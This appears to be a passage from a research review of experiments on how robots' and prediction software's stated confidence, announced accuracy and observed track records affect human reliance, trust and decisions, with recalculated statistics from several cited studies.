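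Participants started each mission with 5 points, which counted towards a cash bonus. They lost all 5 if the robot hit a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they steered themselves. If the robot's chance of success was p, letting it drive the whole way left them with 5p points on average, and aborting left them with 2. Letting the robot drive was therefore better than aborting whenever p was above 40%. Steering for 30 moves lost them as many points as aborting.

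Missions with informed reports failed significantly less often than missions without reports. The paper calls this a moderate effect and gives a Cramér's V of 0.22 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). But the test statistic it reports, from 904 missions, implies a smaller effect:

V = √(19.813 / 904) ≈ 0.15

The test also seems to treat every mission as independent, although each participant did several, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

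Participants also aborted more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably missions that nobody completed. Aborting was sensible when the robot was likely to fail, but in the vase example it would keep the vase safe without getting it off the table.

To see who was in control, the researchers compared the number of moves each side made:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / all moves

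If the robot made 24 moves and the participant made 8, the result is 0.5. Participants steered more when an informed report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". The score measures how much participants took over, but not whether they did so in the right places. Someone who steered around the craters could get the same score as someone who steered across open ground and then let the robot drive into the debris.

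The reports hardly changed how much people said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its capability and reliability were slightly higher with informed reports, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). Working with a robot that drove well raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. People seem to have based their trust on the driving and used the reports to decide when to take over. This is a good result, because the reports changed behavior without making the robot seem better than it was.

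In a companion experiment, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*) tested reports that compared the robot's ability with its operator's expectations. For example, a robot could report good confidence in reaching the goal within two minutes but bad confidence in reaching it within one. They found that the reports improved performance and led to better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive. Trust also increased, unlike in the first experiment.

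### Deciding whether to send the truck

An owner who must allow or refuse a task before it starts is in much the same position as the dispatcher of FaMSeC's doughnut truck. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) summarizes an experiment in which 255 people played the dispatcher online. Each person decided 30 times whether to send the truck. Some saw a verbal rating of the likely outcome, some saw a rating of the truck's planner, some saw both, and some saw neither.

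A successful delivery earned 1 point, a capture by the motorcycle gang cost 1 point, and keeping the truck at home cost 0.25. If the truck's chance of success was p, the average score for sending it was

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is better than −0.25 whenever p is above 37.5%.

Suppose the truck has an 80% chance of success on 15 of the maps and a 20% chance on the other 15. A dispatcher who can't tell them apart does best by always sending the truck, for an average total of 0 points. More trust in the truck can't raise that total. A dispatcher who can tell them apart can send the truck only on the easy maps and average 15 × 0.6 − 15 × 0.25 = 5.25 points.

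In the experiment, either report or both together had a strong positive effect on the score and a weaker one on trust. The reports made almost no difference to how long people took to decide, although the researchers had expected them to speed up decisions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* adds that people who received both reports completed more deliveries than those in the other groups. One possible reason is that the second report helps people tell a bad plan from a hard map. Neither publication gives the average scores, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the reports achieved.

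### A robot that gives its confidence as a percentage

These reports used words such as "good", but Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested a robot that gave a number. The simulated robot scouted buildings in a foreign town and told its human partner whether each one was safe. The partner then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to search the whole town again.

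One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, and about one in six of its assessments was wrong. Some participants received only the robot's assessment. Others also received its sensor readings, or a sentence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment". When the camera missed a gunman, another sensor could still detect signs of danger. This conflict lowered the robot's confidence, so the percentage it reported tended to be lower when it was wrong.

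The analysis included 140 people in six groups. Among those with the faulty robot, people who received only its assessments made the correct decision 71.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% for those who also received its confidence. The share of successful missions was 52% in the first group and 97% in the second. With the perfect robot, the extra information made no significant difference, though people who received it made the correct decision somewhat less often (87.8% against 93.4%). This could be chance, but people may also rely too little on a robot that is always right when it reports being only 78% sure.

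Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My Looks?*, repeated the test with 61 students at a US military school. Each student did eight missions of 15 buildings, and the robot stated its confidence in four of them. The robot was wrong about 3 buildings in every mission. Stated confidence raised the share of correct decisions from 69.0% to 85.1%. Decisions did not change significantly when the robot looked like a dog, or when it admitted its mistakes and promised to learn from them.

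Students followed 89.3% of the robot's recommendations without stated confidence and 78.9% with it. The researchers point out that the second figure almost matches the 80% of recommendations that were correct. However, a match like this doesn't show that people followed the right ones. Someone who followed a random 80% would make the correct decision only 68% of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

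The published averages allow a better test. A person decides correctly by following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. If c is the share of recommendations they follow, k is the share of their decisions that are correct, and e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

share of decisions in which they follow wrong advice = (c − k + e) / 2

For students who received the robot's confidence, this gives (0.789 − 0.851 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.069. Since 20% of the advice was wrong, they followed 0.069 / 0.2, or about 35%, of the wrong advice. The table applies the same calculation, which is not in either paper, to the faulty robot from 2016 and the robot from 2018. The 2016 figures are rougher because some teams had to search a town more than once.

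| Experiment and information | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, assessment only | 78% | 57% | 71.9% |
| 2016, with sensor readings | 91% | 34% | 87.0% |
| 2016, with confidence | 96% | 28% | 91.9% |
| 2018, assessment only | 86% | About 100% | 69.0% |
| 2018, with confidence | 90% | 35% | 85.1% |

In both experiments, people who were told how confident the robot was followed more of its correct advice and much less of its wrong advice. Always obeying the robot would have been correct about 83% of the time in the 2016 experiment and 80% in the 2018 one. People who were told its confidence did better than that, while people who received only its assessments did worse.

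An owner who looked only at the questionnaires would wrongly conclude that the faulty robot was as good as the perfect one. In 2016, people who received the robot's confidence rated their trust in the faulty robot at 6.15 out of 7 and in the perfect one at 6.18. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot this much because the extra information made it more useful.

Stated confidence also made people feel that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the number contained no information about that. In 2018, students could name the parts that needed repair 41% of the time without stated confidence and 28% of the time with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who weren't given a number had to work out for themselves what was wrong. An owner who relies on a robot's estimate might likewise take longer to notice a damaged camera.

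None of these experiments compared words with numbers, so it isn't clear which work better. Wang and colleagues cite a study of medical decisions in which people did better with percentages (67%) than with frequencies (2 out of 3), but said they preferred words.

### From these experiments to a household robot

All of these robots were simulated. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, used a real wheeled robot that updated its report during the task. When a cardboard box blocked its path, the robot's report changed from high confidence to "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed itself and reported "very good confidence", so the supervisor let it continue. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* lists this work among its studies with human participants,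 but Conlon was the supervisor in all 10 runs. The demonstration shows that the system works, but it doesn't show whether the system would help an ordinary owner. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir call for full studies with human participants.

Updating the estimate also addresses a weakness of reports made in advance, which can go out of date. If someone moves a lamp in front of the shelf after the robot has given its estimate, the owner may still be relying on the old number. In the simulated tests, however, each full reassessment took an average of 46 seconds.

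Another limit is that Wang and colleagues' robot reported its confidence in a judgement about the world, not in its ability to complete a task. A household robot could similarly report that it is 78% sure the object on the table is a vase, but the user would still not know how likely the robot is to drop it.

The robots in the grid and delivery experiments also had an advantage that a household robot would lack, because they assessed themselves by simulating the same artificial world in which they then acted. In the grid experiment, the robot had planned its route using the positions of all the hazards, including those that participants couldn't yet see, so its report gave them new information. A robot that estimates its chances from a camera image of the living room may not know much that its owner can't see. The learned estimates in earlier sections were often little better than an average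 success rate when they were made before the robot started moving.

These experiments also didn't give any participants a track record to use instead. Those without reports could learn only from what they saw the robot do. People do respond to such experience. According to Wang and colleagues, Desai and colleagues found that drops in a robot's reliability during a search-and-rescue task affected how often people switched between levels of autonomy. But experience of a robot that is right 80% of the time doesn't reveal which 20% of its advice to reject. A detailed record might, for example by showing how often the scout was wrong when its camera and microphone disagreed. The experiments therefore show that a good estimate can guide decisions better than a person's own impressions, but they don't show whether it can do better than a good record.

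The stakes were also low, since participants risked only some points or time. Wang and colleagues mention a study in which people complied with an incompetent robot when the consequences were fairly trivial. People might be more careful if the robot could break something valuable.

### When the report is wrong

In the grid experiment, participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Two of the five report levels were "bad" and "very bad", so a participant who took over whenever they saw either one would have taken over in about 40% of missions with random reports, regardless of the hazards. Participants had little chance to discover that reports were random, since they saw reports in only about four missions and nobody told them this was possible.

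Random reports are a poor test of overconfidence because they are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while an overconfident robot consistently encourages misuse. The grid experiment may have included overconfident robots by accident. According to the paper's description, the robot computed an informed report by simulating its normal plan, even if it would then depart from that plan half the time. These reports would have been too optimistic, but the paper doesn't give separate results for the people who received them.

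People can sometimes correct for a robot's overconfidence if they learn how each attempt turned out. Wang and colleagues' participants found out whether the robot had been right after entering each building, so they could develop their own rule, such as ignoring any assessment with less than 75% confidence. In the 2018 experiment, putting on and removing the gear took 40 seconds, and an injury added 180 seconds. The gear was worth wearing if the chance of danger was above 40/180, or 22%. With a calibrated robot, a partner should have gone in without it only when the robot was more than 78% confident that the building was safe. If the robot always overstated its confidence by 15 percentage points, the partner could learn to require 93% instead. An owner who asks for a novel task gets no such feedback until the robot has tried it, and the robot may break several vases in the process.

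Even a calibrated report can lead to worse decisions if it is only weakly related to the outcome. Suppose that the doughnut truck again has an 80% chance of success on half the maps and a 20% chance on the other half, but its report identifies the type of map correctly only 65% of the time. After a "good" report, its chance of success is 59%, and after a "bad" one it is 41%:

0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59

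0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.41

Both are above the 37.5% threshold, so the dispatcher should send the truck every time, for an average of 0 points. A dispatcher who keeps the truck at home after every "bad" report will average 15 × 0.18 − 15 × 0.25 = −1.05 points, which is worse than having no report.

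## What people do when stated confidence and observed performance disagree

Suppose a robot reports a 90% chance of success before each of 20 attempts, and its owner sees it succeed only 11 times. The robot experiments in the previous section can't show how the owner would react, because no participant received a track record that could contradict the robot's stated confidence.

In experiments with prediction software, researchers separately varied the software's confidence in one prediction, its announced accuracy, and the accuracy people saw for themselves. For a robot, the equivalents would be its success estimate, the manufacturer's published record, and the owner's experience.

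Unlike a robot, however, this software can't break anything when it is wrong, and people could use their own guess instead. The experiments show how people weigh the numbers, but people may act differently when a robot could break a vase.

Ideally, an owner would combine the robot's estimate with its track record. Suppose the robot reported a 90% chance of success before 10 attempts and succeeded in 6, then reported 50% before 10 others and succeeded in 2. Its overall success rate is 40%. If it now reports 90% for the vase, the owner's best guess is 60%, the success rate of earlier attempts with the same estimate, rather than the reported 90% or the overall 40%.

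### Announced accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a guess, saw the software's prediction, and could then change their answer. After 20 predictions, they learned how often the software had been right and how often they had been right. They then made 20 more.

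The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the software and measured how much they relied on it. One measure was how often participants who disagreed with the software switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw identical predictions. Some read that the software's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others received no figure. Before they saw any results, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often they switched to the software's prediction. After they learned that the software had been right 80% of the time, it explained only 1.4%. For reported trust, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Paying people for correct answers made no significant difference.

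In the second experiment, with 757 people, the announced accuracy was 60% or 90%. When the software got all 20 predictions right, people still switched more often if the announced figure was 90%. When it got only 11 right, the announcement had no significant effect. Disregarding the 90% figure was reasonable because it probably didn't apply to these cases. Software with that accuracy would get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20 predictions. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the announcement still had an effect after a score of 11 out of 20, but the announced figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%.

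People who read that the software's accuracy was 95% and then saw 80% agreed with it slightly more often than before. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compare the software with themselves, since only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the software in the first half. This was an exploratory analysis. But when the announced accuracy was 90% and the observed accuracy was 55%, even people who had done worse than the software didn't clearly rely on it more.

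If owners make the same comparison, they could react in opposite ways to an 80% success rate, depending on the task. That rate might impress someone who is bad at folding fitted sheets if the robot is folding them, but not someone who has never dropped a vase if the robot is carrying one.

An announced figure can also increase reliance even when it is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) had groups of 80 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the software was right 87% of the time. People who saw the software's predictions were right 62% of the time, and those who were also told its accuracy were right 75% of the time.

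The researchers then announced false accuracies of 70%, 60% and 50%. People followed the software only a little less as the figure fell. Even at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, they followed it more than people who received no figure. When the researchers added that 50% meant the software was correct "5 out of 10 times", the share of predictions people followed fell by about 10 percentage points, to roughly the same level as among people who received no figure.

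A robot that reports a 50% chance of success might likewise gain some trust just by giving a number. Wording the estimate as a count, as Sheidlower and colleagues did, may reduce this effect. But people in the medical study mentioned earlier did better with percentages, so it isn't clear which wording is best.

### High confidence and a poor record

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the software's confidence to the speed-dating task. Beside each prediction, participants saw a score for how likely it was to be correct. They divided 1,224 people into eight groups, one for each combination of these conditions:

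| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each prediction | 50% to 80% | 80% to 100% |
| Announced accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Observed accuracy in the first 20 predictions | 55% | 95% |

In some groups, software with high confidence was right only 55% of the time, while in others, software with low confidence was right 95% of the time.

After each prediction, participants estimated the chance that the software was right, which the researchers call belief. The researchers also recorded how often people's final answers agreed with the software and how often people switched to its answer. At the end, participants rated their trust in the software during each half. Every group saw the same 20 predictions in the second half, so any differences between groups came from the confidence scores and from what people already knew about the software's accuracy.

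The table shows Cohen's d, the difference between the high and low groups measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The first two rows have two values each because the groups saw different predictions in the first half. The first value is for software that was right 55% of the time and the second for software that was right 95%, although participants didn't yet know how accurate it was.

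| What differed | Belief | Agreement | Switching | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first half | 0.72, 0.47 | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Announced accuracy, first half | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.17, 0.30 | 0.37, 0.21 |
| Confidence, second half | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Announced accuracy, second half | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy, second half | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

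Higher stated confidence made people think each prediction was more likely to be right, but it had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted the software. Announced accuracy did affect trust. Once people had seen the software's accuracy, it affected trust and switching far more than stated confidence or announced accuracy did. In the second half, the 95% intervals for stated confidence rule out an effect above 0.17 on agreement, switching or trust.

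Even the effect on belief was modest compared with the difference in confidence. In the first half, high confidence raised belief by about 7 percentage points among people whose software was right 55% of the time. The confidence scores differed by about 25 points, assuming they averaged near the middle of their ranges.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also point out that people could change their beliefs without changing their decisions. Someone who follows the software whenever they think it is probably right will follow it whether they put its chance of being right at 62% or 69%. A 7-point difference could matter to the owner of the vase, who needs a chance of success above 80% and might refuse at 76% but agree at 83%.

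People had some reason to give confidence little weight here. For three of the four prediction models, confidence correlated only weakly (0.18 to 0.28) with whether a prediction was right. Participants also learned only how many of the 20 predictions were correct, not which ones, so they couldn't check whether the confident predictions were right more often.

On the other hand, participants gave a lot of weight to a short record. A score of 11 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run accuracy from 32% to 77%. In the second half, the software was right 80% of the time in every group, while participants' first guesses were right 63% of the time, but those who had seen the software do badly earlier still followed it less than the others did.

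It is less clear whether people punish software for being confident and wrong. Rechkemmer and Yin tested whether the effect of confidence depended on observed accuracy and found no significant interaction on any measure, although the one for reported trust came close (p = 0.06). But in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices rated models with high confidence and low performance as the least trustworthy. Seeing individual mistakes may matter, because a confident "dog" label under a photo of a cat is obviously wrong, whereas a score of 11 out of 20 doesn't show how confident the software was in its 9 mistakes.

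Harris and colleagues also tested how people react when a model assigns low confidence to its mistakes. Their 130 participants corrected a model that sorted photos of cats and dogs. Half saw it make mistakes on cats and dogs, and the other half saw it make mistakes on animals it had never learned to recognize, such as squirrels. The second group found the model's workings clearer but did not rate its performance higher or feel more willing to rely on it. Similarly, an owner might understand why a robot reports low confidence for a novel task without trusting the robot more.

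### Confidence that varies from case to case

Each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw either mostly low or mostly high confidence scores. A robot's owner would more likely hear 90% for one task and 50% for another. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence that varied in this way with 72 people, who predicted whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Half of them saw the software's confidence beside each case, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people.

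These participants chose the software's answer over their own more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without confidence scores, people relied on it about equally in every case. The same pattern appeared when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the software's prediction. An owner is in a similar position when deciding whether to allow a task before the robot moves.

This result differs from Rechkemmer and Yin's, in which confidence hardly affected reliance. Participants in this study could compare high and low scores from the same software, and they learned after each case whether the software had been right. The scores were well calibrated. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ. This study also had only nine people in each of its eight groups.

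Although people targeted their reliance better, their final answers were no more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the software 75% of the time, and the software was more accurate at every level of confidence. Cases where its confidence was low were usually hard for people too, so using their own answer didn't help, and they mostly agreed with it already when its confidence was high.

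A warning is useful only if the person has a better alternative. The owner of the vase can carry it themselves. People in the earlier robot experiments could steer around a crater or put on protective gear, and their decisions did improve. This null result is therefore weak evidence about household tasks that people find easy.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether correcting a model's probabilities changes what people do with them. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay. Each person saw 20 forecasts and learned the outcome after each one.

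Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it did not significantly change people's trust or how closely their actions followed the forecasts. This isn't surprising, because people can hardly detect an error of 6 to 9 percentage points from 20 outcomes. They did notice when outcomes were unrelated to the forecasts, and gave that version the lowest trust ratings.

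The researchers also tried adjusting the calibrated probabilities to allow for how people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky decisions, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A common formula for the perceived probability is

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. A robot would have to report about 91% for its owner to act as if the chance were 80%.

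This adjustment made people's actions follow the forecasts more closely in both experiments, but again it did not affect trust. It would also make a robot look overconfident to anyone who compares its estimates with its record, for example if it reports 91% but succeeds 80% of the time. That disagreement might lead an owner to ignore the estimates.

### Direct experience of a robot

A robot may fail the first time its owner uses it. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments, with 106 and 129 participants, in which people had to find the exit of a virtual maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a robot guide. Some guides went straight to the exit, some took a long way round, and some stopped in a corner with no exit.

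The paper reports a 53% drop in trust after the robot performed poorly. An earlier version, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), reports that 53% of people trusted the robot less. These are different claims. If the share of people who trusted the robot fell from 80% to 38%, that would be a 53% drop, but it would equal only 42% of all participants. Either way, one bad experience had a large effect.

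Reported trust also correlated strongly (0.745) with people's decisions to use the robot. But after each round, the survey asked people whether they had trusted the robot when they made their choice, so some may have given the answer that best fitted what they had done.

A large loss of trust after one failure can be reasonable if people know nothing else about the robot. If someone starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, one failure should lower their estimate of the robot's chance of success from 50% to 33%. If they had first seen a record of 40 successes in 50 attempts, the same failure should lower it only from 79% to 77%. A published record could therefore help users keep trusting a good robot that happens to fail early. But Yin and colleagues' participants gave their own short experience so much weight that owners might react strongly to a failure even when they can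 see the record.

Owners also have to decide how much their experience of one task matters for another. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, by Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to go or give up points to take control. They first saw the results of five search missions in different weather, then made decisions about mapping and firefighting without seeing any results for those tasks. Mapping required the same ability to fly in bad weather, while firefighting required a different ability but a similar attitude to risk.

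Half the participants believed another person was controlling the drone, and the other half believed it was a robot. The second group carried over judgements from the search task to mapping and firefighting. Their ratings of the drone's capability, out of 100, changed by an average of 14 points for mapping and 17 for firefighting, while their ratings of its willingness to take risks changed by 22 and 16 points. They therefore carried over each judgement somewhat more to the task where it was relevant. But the difference for capability was only 3 points, so they still assumed that a drone that was good at taking photos would be fairly good at fighting fires.

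People's overall trust in a drone was a poor predictor of whether they handed over control. Including their ratings of how capable the drone was and how much risk it took improved the predictions. For example, people who wanted to play safe were less likely to let a drone decide if they thought it took risks. Similarly, an owner might trust a robot's grip but carry a vase themselves because the robot moves too fast near a lamp.

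People who thought they were working with a human reported more trust than those who thought they were working with a robot, but they did not hand over control significantly more often. An experiment that compared a robot's estimate with its track record could also find a difference in reported trust without a matching difference in behavior, so it would need to measure both.

### Judging the task and judging the robot

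These results may arise because people use stated confidence to judge the particular task and the track record to judge the robot. An owner would then use the robot's estimate to judge its chances with this vase, and its past performance to decide whether to trust the robot at all. One participant in Sheidlower and colleagues' study described using both in much this way.

In Rechkemmer and Yin's study, the software's stated confidence affected how much people believed its individual predictions but not how much they trusted the software. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants used confidence to decide when to rely on the software. In the grid experiment with a simulated robot, confidence reports affected who took control but hardly changed reported trust.

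Observed accuracy also changed people's belief in individual predictions, with an effect of 0.45. This makes sense, because a source that is often wrong is more likely to be wrong about any given prediction.

If people judge the source by its record, they should also take its confidence less seriously when the record is poor, but the evidence for this is mixed. As predicted, confidence had a larger effect on belief when the announced accuracy was high. But the effect was not significantly smaller among people who had seen the software get only 11 of 20 predictions right (p = 0.25), even though seeing this greatly reduced their trust. An owner who behaved this way might distrust an unreliable robot in general but still be too optimistic about the vase when the robot reports a 90% chance of success.

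The apparent division might also come from how the questions were asked. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants rated each prediction on the same scale as the confidence score they had just read, which could have pulled their answers towards that score. They rated their trust only at the end, on a different scale.

Stated confidence can affect trust in its source under some conditions. In Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiment, it was associated with high trust even in the faulty robot. Participants could learn from each building that the robot's confidence was informative, while Rechkemmer and Yin's participants had no way to learn this.

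A direct test would use two robots with the same success rate. One would report higher estimates before its successes than before its failures, while the other would report the same estimates in random order. After watching both, people would rate their trust in each robot on its next task and overall, using the same scale. They should trust the two equally if they judge a robot only by its record, but trust the first more if they also notice whether its estimates are informative.
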